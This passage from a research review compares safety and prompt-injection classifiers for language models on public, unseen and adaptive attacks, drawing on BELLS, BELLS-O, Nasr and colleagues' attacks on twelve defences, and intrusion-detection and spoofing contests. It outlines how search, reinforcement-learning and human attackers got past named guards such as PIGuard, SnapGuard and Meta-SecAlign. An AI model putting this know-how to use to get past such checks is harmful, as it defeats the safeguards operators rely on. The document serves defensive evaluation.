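The paper gives inconsistent prompt counts for its dataset. The rows of one table sum to 1,545 prompts, 610 of them harmless, but its bottom line gives 1,445 and 510. The two jailbreak collections have 500 and 200 prompts in that table but 401 and 299 in another. The smaller totals are probably right, since they reproduce the overall accuracy of all ten models and eight of the nine public scores. The exception is WildGuard's public score of 41.5%, which doesn't match any whole number of correct answers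 out of 145, so its row is approximate.

### Other differences between the two sets

Qwen3Guard's gap of at least 53 points still needs an explanation. Young's new prompts differ from the public ones in more than when they were written, and Young acknowledges that they may be biased towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

Some of the prompts labeled harmful look harmless. The published examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, a trainee locksmith asking how lockpicking works, and a customer asking for a refund after missing a return deadline because of a death in the family. The first is a request for safety advice. The last might matter to a shop's customer service bot, but it contains nothing that a guard model for dangerous content should flag. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement),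 but the labels may still reflect a stricter policy than the one a guard model enforces.

Disputed labels cannot explain all of Qwen3Guard's gap, though. The business, social engineering and borderline groups, whose examples look the most innocent, contain 48 prompts. Even if Qwen3Guard missed all 48, excluding them would raise its detection rate to only 56% on the remaining 87, still 33 points below its rate on public prompts.

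The style of the new prompts is a more likely cause. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that public safety datasets overuse alarming words and, as a result, contain many near-duplicates. A classifier that reacts to alarming words will miss Young's calmer prompts, whether or not they are new. This weakness matters because attackers can also write politely, but new prompts written in the datasets' alarming style would not reveal it.

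Familiarity also doesn't explain the differences in scores within the public set. Developers had access to all of these prompts, yet Young reports pooled error rates of 57% and 55% on the two jailbreak collections, compared with 9% to 28% on the JailbreakBench categories. For 291 prompts, at least seven of the ten models were wrong. At least 146 of those prompts must be public, because only 145 prompts are new.

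The study cannot prove contamination, and Young also lists distribution shift, overfitting to a style of prompt and real differences in ability as possible causes of the gap. Young did not find another test that could replace new prompts. Qwen3Guard had the largest gap, even though its accuracy varied by only 1.0 point when Young changed the template around the prompt, which Young suggests may indicate good generalisation.

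### The classifier with the smallest gap

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest drop in Young's table because, by Young's scoring, it was little better than guessing on either set. It detected 49.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 34.3% of harmless ones. A classifier that flagged half of all prompts at random would have no drop at all, because it would detect 50% of both seen and unseen attacks.

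The gap also doesn't account for how many harmless prompts a classifier blocks. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B detected 46% to 53% of the new attacks, compared with 29% to 36% for Qwen3Guard, but it wrongly blocked 34.3% of harmless prompts. An operator could detect about as many new attacks by using Qwen3Guard and randomly blocking 28% of the prompts it passes. This combination would wrongly block the same share of harmless prompts as Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, while detecting 49% to 54% of the new attacks and about 93% of the public ones.

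Young also observes that smaller models beat larger ones from the same family and suggests that the smaller ones may overfit less. A simpler explanation for Meta's models is that the smaller one flags more prompts, both harmful and harmless. LlamaGuard-3-1B detected 57.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 21.8% for the 8B version, but it also wrongly flagged 35.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.7%.

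Some of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's poor result may come from the scoring. Young also reports that the model allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, though it failed to detect half of them. Many of its answers were probably neither a refusal nor an approval, and Young's accuracy scores count those as errors. In 11.1% of its responses, the model answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. An operator who blocked every prompt without a readable verdict would get a much higher detection rate.

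Despite these faults, ranking the nine models by gap in accuracy alone would put this one first and Qwen3Guard last.

### The same models on plainer new prompts

New prompts that state their purpose openly would help separate the effect of novelty from that of disguise. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) uses 300 harmful prompts of this kind, written by hand and excluding borderline cases, and 420 from public datasets. All 720 are harmful, so the mix of harmful and benign prompts cannot distort the comparison. Five of the guard models are the same releases that Young tested.

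| Model | Young, gap in points | BELLS-O, detection, public | BELLS-O, detection, hand-written | BELLS-O, gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 53 to 62 | 97.9% | 91.0% | 6.9 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 18 to 27 | 22.4% | 14.3% | 8.1 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 31 to 40 | 96.0% | 87.0% | 9.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 39 to 48 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 11.7 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 22 to 31 | 91.5% | 78.9% | 12.6 |

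All five did worse on the hand-written prompts, but only by 7 to 13 points. Of the five, Qwen3Guard had the largest gap in Young's study and the smallest here. If it had merely memorised public prompts, it should have done badly on both new sets, so most of its gap in Young's study probably comes from the disguises and the debatable labels.

A difference in scoring may also contribute. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial", which Waibl and colleagues counted as harmful. If they had not, the model's detection rate on all of their harmful prompts would have been 82.3% instead of 94.9%. Young mentions only the labels "Safe" and "Unsafe" and does not explain how the study treated "Controversial". Qwen3Guard seems especially likely to give that label to a dubious request in a professional setting.

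All 24 systems in this part of BELLS-O did worse on the hand-written prompts than on the public ones. Nine of them are general language models, which the researchers asked whether each prompt was harmful. The median drop, calculated from the published rates, was 9.1 points for the general models and 11.7 for the 15 specialised systems. The general models are not purpose-built guards, although their training data may well include the public prompts. Much of the specialised systems' drop therefore seems to come from the hand-written prompts being harder, and perhaps two or three points from familiarity with public datasets.

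Some classifiers show large differences that the medians don't reflect. Meta's Llama Guard 4 detected 80.6% of the public prompts and 52.0% of the hand-written ones, a gap of 28.6 points that can't be inferred from its public score.

A vendor might prefer to have a language model write its new prompts because this is cheaper. BELLS-O includes 380 prompts written this way, and Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 77.4% of them but only 41.9% of the hand-written ones. Waibl and colleagues had used Haiku to choose which generated prompts to keep, so those prompts may be easier for it to detect. In an early run, a small Mistral model scored about 97% overall on a test whose generated prompts came from another Mistral model. Its score fell to 94% after the researchers had an unrelated model reword those prompts. An "unseen" score may therefore be too high if a model closely related to the classifier wrote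 or selected the prompts.

### Harmful content and suspicious form

These comparisons mostly concern content, but jailbreaks also have a recognisable form, which a classifier can learn without learning the content. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, built the benchmark BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O, to distinguish the two. It sorts prompts by harmfulness (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether the question is posed directly or inside a jailbreak. It contains 330 direct prompts at each level of harmfulness, mostly from public datasets, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions.

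Mariaccia and colleagues tested five specialised systems and six general models. They told each general model to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was not.

| System | Detection, harmful jailbreaks | Detection, direct harmful requests | False positive rate, direct harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General models* | | | |
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Grok 2 | 89.0% | 84.0% | 7.2% |
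| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% |
| *Specialised systems* | | | |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (Protect AI) | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

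(The paper's main table appears to have the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round. The column headed "adversarial" closely matches the average of the paper's separate results for direct requests, so the table above swaps them.)

LLM Guard caught four in five harmful questions inside a jailbreak but almost none of the same kind asked directly. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that several specialised systems recognise the surface patterns of known jailbreaks rather than harm itself. A post about the project, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, explains that such systems flag anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. They also miss harmful requests in forms they don't recognise. LLM Guard did well against some elaborate jailbreaks but detected none that used simple encodings. The "bitter lesson" of the title is that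 general ability beats specialised training. NeMo, the best of the specialised systems, is a general model (GPT-3.5) with a detailed prompt.

One objection is that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are meant to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, so their low scores on direct requests reflect their purpose rather than how well they handle new attacks. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real misuse filter faces every kind of threat. This is a fair reason to test the products on direct requests, but it doesn't make those requests "unseen attacks". Llama Guard 4 is a better comparison because it is meant for direct requests. It detected about 63% of them on average across the 11 harm categories, less than any of the general models. The scores also depend on how the requests are labeled. In the category "expert advice", Llama Guard 4 detected 46.7% and GPT-4 only 30.0%, perhaps because GPT-4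 classifies many of those requests as acceptable.

*GuardNet* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that a Protect AI detector had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlaps with public data but scored zero on 200 JailbreakBench prompts, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. But JailbreakBench consists of plain requests, and Protect AI's LLM Guard also missed nearly all plain requests in BELLS. *GuardNet* also counts JailbreakBench as unseen, although Young counts it as public data.

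By 2026 the best specialised systems had caught up with general models on direct requests. In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of them and the best general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5%, both with very few false positives. On jailbreaks, however, the results still support the 2025 explanation. Waibl and colleagues created 6,406 new prompts by applying 13 known techniques to harmful and harmless requests. They also tested the systems on a public collection of jailbreaks that people had used in practice.

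| System | Detection, public jailbreaks | Detection, new jailbreaks | Harmless requests flagged in the same new wrappers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 97.5% | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M (Meta) | 93.1% | 17.6% | 12.9% |
| PIGuard | 91.8% | 53.5% | 52.3% |
| LLM Guard | 72.0% | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.2% | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.6% | 83.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 84.5% | 11.5% |

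The three general models did about equally well on both sets, so the new prompts were no harder for them. The four dedicated detectors lost between 12 and 76 points. Prompt Guard 2's 17.6% is an average calculated from its results for each technique. It caught 68.9% of the new prompts that rely on role-play and similar framing but none of the encoded ones, which may explain its drop. In Akhi's experiment, too, new wording lowered performance only slightly, while new attack types lowered it a lot. General models also miss some attack types, with a median detection rate of only 10.1% on requests drawn as ASCII art.

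On the new prompts, PIGuard and LLM Guard flagged harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate, so their verdicts gave almost no information about whether a request was harmful. Some operators may be happy with this because they would rather block anything that looks like a jailbreak. Waibl and colleagues count a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless. If they counted it as harmful, many of these false positives would be correct detections. Tests on ordinary harmless text would not reveal this behaviour. On two public prompt injection datasets, PIGuard detected 92.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of harmless prompts.

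## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the classifier

Nearly all the attacks in the last two sections were fixed. When researchers let the attacker adapt to the classifier, they usually measure much higher attack success rates, and some of the largest increases are for the classifiers that did best against fixed attacks.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers first ran into this problem with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how, for years, leading conferences published new defences that other researchers then broke with variants of simple, well-known attacks. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. This is the closest precedent for safety classifiers, because it showed that an attacker can fool a model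 and the detector guarding it at the same time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) later reported more broken defences.

The field gradually adopted rules that computer security already had:

- The attacker knows how the defence works. This principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military codes in 1883.
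- The attacker designs the attack around this particular defence. Running a general-purpose attack unchanged is not enough.
- The tester does not artificially limit the attacker's computing power. If a cluster of ordinary GPUs can beat a defence in a day, the defence is not truly secure.
- The people proposing a defence try as hard as they can to break it, and report success only if they fail.

These rules were fairly easy to follow for image classifiers. An algorithm that needs little compute can change every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the classifier's error, and it does this better than any person. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because a word is either replaced or not. GCG, a well-known attack that adapts the image method to text, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words).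 Most developers of defences for language models therefore reused old attack prompts or ran a general-purpose attack with little compute. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how image classifiers were tested a decade earlier.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

To show how much this matters, they attacked twelve published defences. All their attackers follow the same loop, in which they propose some attacks, score the results and use the most promising attacks to write the next batch.

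| Attacker | How it improves its attempts | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the model's internal numbers to choose replacement words | Tried on one defence only |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains a language model to write attacks that score well | 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case |
| Search | Asks a language model to rewrite the best earlier attempts | Up to 800 queries for each test case |
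| People | Compete online for $20,000 in prizes | More than 500 participants |

Eight of the twelve defences are not safety classifiers. Three of the eight change the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request at the end. For two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, had success rates as low as 1%. But the search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four language models tested. Against the third defence, RPO, 98% of the reinforcement learning attacks succeeded.

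Another three defences retrain the language model. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed every time. The last two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, run the model through a hidden test and raise an alarm if outside text changes its behaviour. Data Sentinel's developers had reported almost no missed attacks, but the reinforcement learning attacker got past it in every case.

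### Results for the four classifiers

The remaining four defences are classifiers that check text for prompt injection: Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small fine-tuned text models, and Model Armor is proprietary. In the results below, all four protect an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes.

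| Classifier | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, search | Median queries to first success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 58.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39.2% |

Model Armor and Prompt Guard barely reduced the success rate of one fixed attack included in the benchmark, so even a test without an adaptive attacker showed that they were weak here. Protect AI's detector halved that attack's success rate, but also nearly halved the agent's utility.

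PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive search attack beat it in 71% of cases. It was still the most resistant of the four detectors, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would remain as resistant if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

The classifiers made the attacker work harder. The median successful search took 13 queries without a classifier and 21 to 46 with one. These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate the extra effort, but a few dozen queries is still very little. The attacker also saw the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. An operator can hide that score, but anyone can download the three small classifiers and practise on a private copy.

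Results for a second language model show that the success rate of a fixed attack can be misleading. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a classifier, so a vendor could put a useless classifier in front of the model and truthfully report a 0% attack success rate. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini alone, 75% with Prompt Guard and 81% with Protect AI's detector.

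Nasr and colleagues conclude that small fixed test sets are misleading. Public collections of attacks are so limited that developers can easily overfit to them, and real attacks will always differ from those collections because attackers can invent anything. In most uses of machine learning, an overfitted model is still partly useful, but an attacker can look for exactly the cases it gets wrong. Nasr and colleagues add that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

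### Measurements from 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences, two of which are classifiers. For each defence, it uses the most successful of several fixed attacks and the most successful of six adaptive ones. With the language model Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across the seven defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

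| System | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.2% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Prompt Guard (classifier) | 31.2% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign (retrained model) | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |

The averages make the classifiers look better than they were. Against the strongest adaptive attack, Prompt Guard gave Qwen no protection, and PIGuard gave Llama none.

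The choice of test cases also contributed to these increases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so they ran those on only 40. They chose cases in which a fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. That model has no defence for an attacker to adapt to, so its results give a rough idea of the effect of this selection. Its rate rose by 11 points with Qwen and 5 with Llama, whereas PIGuard's rose by 44 and 32. The choice of cases is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but the 20-point average probably overstates the effect of adaptation.

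Meta-SecAlign fine-tunes a language model to ignore instructions in outside text, so it has no separate classifier or threshold. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) applied this method and two others to Qwen3.6-27B and tested each version with six fixed attacks, a basic adaptive attack and PISmith, which trains a new attack model against each target.

| Version of the model | Fixed | Basic adaptive | PISmith |
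|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

Meta-SecAlign seemed to stop most attacks until PISmith succeeded on 94.0% of the test cases. The basic adaptive attack, shown in the middle column, did worse than the fixed attacks on every version. It adapts one old type of attack to the model's chat format, whereas the fixed score counts a success if any of the six attacks works. A vendor could truthfully advertise 5.5% as the result of an adaptive test.

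The fixed test ranked the three defences correctly but got the size of the risk wrong. An operator would make very different decisions at 28.9% than at 94.0%.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents that browse websites. Browser agents read a list of the page's elements as well as a screenshot, while computer agents saw only the screenshot. The attacker added a pop-up that looked ordinary but led somewhere harmful, and the attack succeeded if the agent entered login details, granted a permission or downloaded a file. The fixed test used newly designed pop-ups. In the adaptive test, a language model that knew how the defence worked had up to ten rounds to revise each page.

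| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Computer agent, fixed | Computer agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B (classifier) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Embedding-I (classifier) | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| SnapGuard (classifier) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |

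Across all the defences, including four that only change the agent's prompt, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent. But the fixed pages had already succeeded 81% of the time on browser agents and 78% on computer agents (averaged from the published rates), so adaptation added only 11 to 14 points, and most of the attacks' success came from the new pages themselves. On an older benchmark, where pop-ups show the harmful task openly, several of the same defences had cut attack success to nearly zero.

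SnapGuard appeared to stop most of the fixed attacks, but nearly all of its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, which the test pages triggered because they happened to look plain. Once the attacker could change the pages' appearance, SnapGuard missed about four attacks in five. A fixed test can't show whether a classifier recognises attacks or reacts to an incidental feature of the test pages.

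Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. Attack success fell to 0%, but these were now seen attacks. The false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups also rose from 1.1% to 76.7% with browser agents and from 1.1% to 38.9% with computer agents. Akhi's detector likewise learned to flag harmless encoded text.

### An output filter with no leaks

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) found one defence that completely withstood an adaptive attacker. They hid three secrets, such as a login token, in a chatbot's system prompt, then built an attacker that sends ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds and learns from the replies. It got past every defence that relied on the chatbot to protect itself. It also got past an input screen that combined fixed rules with a language model classifier. That screen failed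 in round 39, sooner than any other defence in the extended test.

The successful defence was an output filter, written as ordinary application code with no trained model. It blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000. Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells security testing for AI systems.

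The filter's task was unusually easy because the operator knew in advance exactly which strings to block. A simple string comparison could find them, and no prompt could change how that comparison worked. A classifier for dangerous advice has no such list, because people can express the same advice in too many ways to list.

The scoring made a perfect result almost certain, because Deep and colleagues checked for leaks by searching each response for the same strings that the filter blocks. If the chatbot reworded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would let it through and the scoring would record no leak. Running far more attacks would probably still have produced a score of zero. The attacker also never saw a partial success to build on. The researchers acknowledge that both checks miss reworded and encoded leaks.

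The filter is still a sensible precaution for passwords and keys, but its result gives little reason to expect that any classifier based on meaning could resist adaptive attacks as well.

### Why the score depends on the attacker

The result of an adaptive test depends on both the defence and the attacker, whereas a fixed test gives roughly the same result whoever runs it. A low attack success rate in an adaptive test may therefore mean a strong defence or a weak attacker.

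PISmith's success rate against Meta-SecAlign varied widely between two experiments. It was 94.0% in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, but only 12.5% with Qwen3-4B and 2.5% with Llama in the one by He and colleagues. The experiments used different language models and tasks. Peng and colleagues also allowed ten tries per test case, while He and colleagues allowed 80 queries for training and then a single try.

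The number of tries alone can change the result completely. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1%, the chance that at least one try succeeds is about 10% over ten tries, 63% over 100 and 99% over 500. If an attack works about a quarter of the time, the chance over ten tries is 94%. Real tries aren't independent, because a good attacker learns from failures and a poor one repeats them. In the chatbot experiment, one defence that put security rules at both ends of the prompt leaked only a fragment of its instructions in the first 25 rounds, but leaked nearly all of them in round 277.

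Knowing how MELON worked also helped the attacker, raising the search attack's success rate against it from 76% with no such knowledge to 95% with full knowledge.

An attacker's skill is hard to measure. Nasr and colleagues tested human attackers and the search attack on the same 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack. A company that hired one of those two as its tester would have reported a lower attack success rate than if it had hired the best.

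In the same competition, a larger share of submitted attacks succeeded with Prompt Guard in place than without it on five of six language models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. Prompt Guard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Different people may have attempted the two versions, and a prize for the shortest successful attack encouraged people who had already succeeded to keep submitting working attacks.

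Comparisons between products can also mislead when each product faces a different attacker. Deep and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, compared with ten for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But each model was attacked by a copy of itself, so Claude may have been a stronger defender, a weaker attacker or both.

Some adaptive attackers are weaker than the fixed attacks they are supposed to improve on. He et al. chose their 40 test cases because at least one of six fixed attacks worked on each when the model had no defence. Their best adaptive attack, with a budget of 200 queries, succeeded on only 23 of the 40 against undefended Qwen. Trying all six fixed attacks on each case would have worked better. This is a reason to be cautious about their own defence, a retrained model that kept the success rate of every adaptive attack at or below 7.5%.

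### Are fixed tests still worth reporting?

Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defence robust based on fixed tests alone. An attacker needs only one attack that works and will look for it, so an average over old attacks doesn't measure how well the defence resists such an attacker. PIGuard, SnapGuard and Meta-SecAlign are all evidence for this view. A rule that required only scores on fixed tests would have let their vendors publish reassuring numbers.

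One advantage of fixed tests is that they need fewer queries. The search attack could use up to 800 queries on each of 80 test cases, or 64,000 for a single combination of classifier and language model, while one fixed attack needs only 80 queries. Anyone can also repeat a fixed test later and compare two products on identical prompts, whereas Nasr and colleagues warn that their adaptive results are not necessarily comparable across defences.

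In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences on 100 public jailbreaks not tuned to any of them. They argue that claims of adaptive robustness cannot excuse a defence whose assumptions fail against off-the-shelf attacks. One of the six was a filter that flags text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials because the jailbreaks were written in fluent English, so an adaptive attacker could not have lowered its detection rate further.

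Failing a fixed test proves that a classifier misses the kind of attack tested, but this matters only if the operator needs protection from it. The filter's inventors designed it for the garbled strings that attacks like GCG produce, and it may still catch those.

Both sides are right about part of this, and a simple inequality shows which part. For a given attacker budget B,

worst-case attack success ≥ attack success in any test within that budget.

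Every test, fixed or adaptive, therefore gives a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. A high attack success rate is conclusive evidence of a weakness, but a low rate never rules one out, because a better attack may exist. Adaptive tests usually give a higher and more useful limit, but not always, as with the 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign.

A classifier prepared for one adaptive attacker can still fail on new fixed attacks. WARD's developers hardened it against adaptive text attacks, but Zhang and colleagues found that it missed nearly all of their fixed pop-ups.

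It makes sense to test classifiers on new fixed attacks first, because this takes less work than adaptive testing. Such attacks were enough to reveal weaknesses in Model Armor, Prompt Guard, WARD and the perplexity filter, if "new" means new to the classifier, even if the attack already existed elsewhere. Only classifiers that pass this test need the adaptive one, and PIGuard and SnapGuard show why passing the first test is not enough. This supports the proposed rule as a minimum requirement, provided that vendors don't present a good score on fixed unseen attacks as evidence of resistance to determined attackers.

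A report would have to give an adaptive result separately from the gap, because an adaptive attacker keeps producing new prompts until one works, which leaves no fixed set of prompts on which to compare detection rates. To interpret the result, a reader would need to know how many tries the attacker had, what feedback it received, how much it knew about the defence and how often it succeeded with the classifier switched off. Without that last figure, which is easy to leave out, a reader could not tell that the 57.5% attack success rate with Prompt Guard was exactly the rate with no classifier.

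## Security fields that already report known and unknown attacks

Researchers in computer security and biometrics have published separate scores for seen and unseen attacks since the late 1990s. They usually call the attacks "known" and "unknown", or "old" and "new". In some results, performance was much worse on unseen attacks. In others it was only slightly worse, and in a few it was better. In several cases, a single attack caused most of the difference.

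### Network intrusions

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. In 1998 DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a comparison of such systems at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*. Real network traffic contains private information, so they built an isolated network that imitated a small Air Force base, with software playing the parts of hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers. Six research groups took part, and the test went as follows:

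1. The groups received seven weeks of traffic with every attack labelled, and tuned their systems on it.
2. They then received two weeks of unlabelled traffic containing both old and new types of attack.
3. They ran their systems and returned a list of suspected attacks, each with a score.
4. Lincoln Laboratory counted the detections and false alarms.

The main results are for a limit of ten false alarms a day. The network carried about 66,000 harmless sessions a day, so the limit is a false positive rate of roughly 0.015%. Old and new attacks were mixed into the same traffic, so both detection rates come with the same false alarm rate, as the proposed rule would require.

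In each of four attack categories, the two best systems detected between 63% and 93% of old attacks on average. They detected fewer than 25% of new attacks in each of two categories, attacks that crash or overload a machine and attacks that give an outsider access to one. Detection did not drop significantly in the other two, scans that look for weaknesses and attacks in which an ordinary user takes full control of a machine. The new scans used the same network services as the old ones, and many of the new takeovers ended in the same visible way, with a session that had administrator rights. AdvGuard's four attack families were also alike in what the detector measured.

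Three systems tried to cover all four categories. All three completely missed the four attacks that Lincoln Laboratory had invented for the test and five of the 11 other new ones. The best system detected about 75% of all attacks, with fewer than two false alarms a day. It caught almost all the old attacks but missed many of the new ones, so the 75% depends on how many of each the organisers included.

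One of the more specialised systems learned how programs normally behave and flagged deviations. It caught all 22 takeover attempts on the one type of machine it monitored, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day.

Lincoln Laboratory designed the next round mainly to measure performance on new attacks. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports that the best systems detected, on average, 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones. Every system entirely missed the same ten of the 58 attack types.

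Some of that gap has little to do with how well the systems generalised. Many systems did not monitor the network service an attack used. Windows NT machines were also new to the evaluation, and developers had little experience with their logs. Lippmann and colleagues point out that some misses can be predicted without a test, because a system cannot detect an attack that leaves no trace in the data it analyses.

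In the 1999 round, each group also stated in advance which attacks its system was meant to detect, and the organisers scored the system only on those. A similar rule would have avoided the argument over LLM Guard's low score on direct harmful requests.

McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that some of the methods used in both rounds were questionable and may have biased the results, and that the organisers had published relatively little about critical matters such as how they validated their test data. The false alarm rates are the most doubtful results. Lippmann and colleagues themselves warn that rates measured on their artificial traffic may not hold on a real network, because the traffic was light and steady and the groups had three weeks of it for tuning. If real traffic caused more false alarms, operators would have to raise their thresholds, and detection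 of both old and new attacks would fall. But unrealistic background traffic is a poor explanation for why the leading systems labelled some new attacks as entirely normal.

Lincoln Laboratory planned a yearly evaluation but stopped after 1999 and turned to helping developers improve their systems. Building and checking a single attack for the 1998 round took a week to a month. The laboratory also distributed its data widely, so anyone could train on the attacks that had been new. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann describe a test bed meant to make such evaluations simpler to run in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*.

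### Synthetic speech and the attack called S10

Some call centres and consumer products identify people by their voices, and an attacker can try to fool them with artificial speech. ASVspoof is a series of contests for software that detects such speech. *ASVspoof* (Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2016) describes the first contest, held in 2015, which sixteen teams entered. The contest used ten methods of generating fake speech, S1 to S10. The training data contained only S1 to S5, while the test data contained all ten. Ranked entries could use no other training data. Specialists in speech synthesis and voice conversion supplied the attacks, which made the attacks more independent of the people building detectors.

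The contest measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fake recordings a detector accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. Twelve of the 16 systems had an average error below 1% on the known attacks. The table shows six of those 12.

| System | Known attacks (S1–S5) | Unknown attacks S6–S9 | Unknown attack S10 | All five unknown attacks |
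|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.408% | 0.394% | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| B | 0.008% | 0.009% | 19.6% | 3.9% |
| D | 0.003% | 0.003% | 26.1% | 5.2% |
| J | 0.025% | 0.033% | 40.7% | 8.2% |
| K | 0.210% | 0.195% | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| L | 0.412% | 7.310% | 35.9% | 13.0% |

System D had the lowest error on known attacks. System A came only tenth on those but was the best on unknown attacks.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n systems without ties,

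ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a system's rank on known attacks and its rank on unknown ones. The correlations below are a reanalysis of the published error rates and do not appear in the paper.

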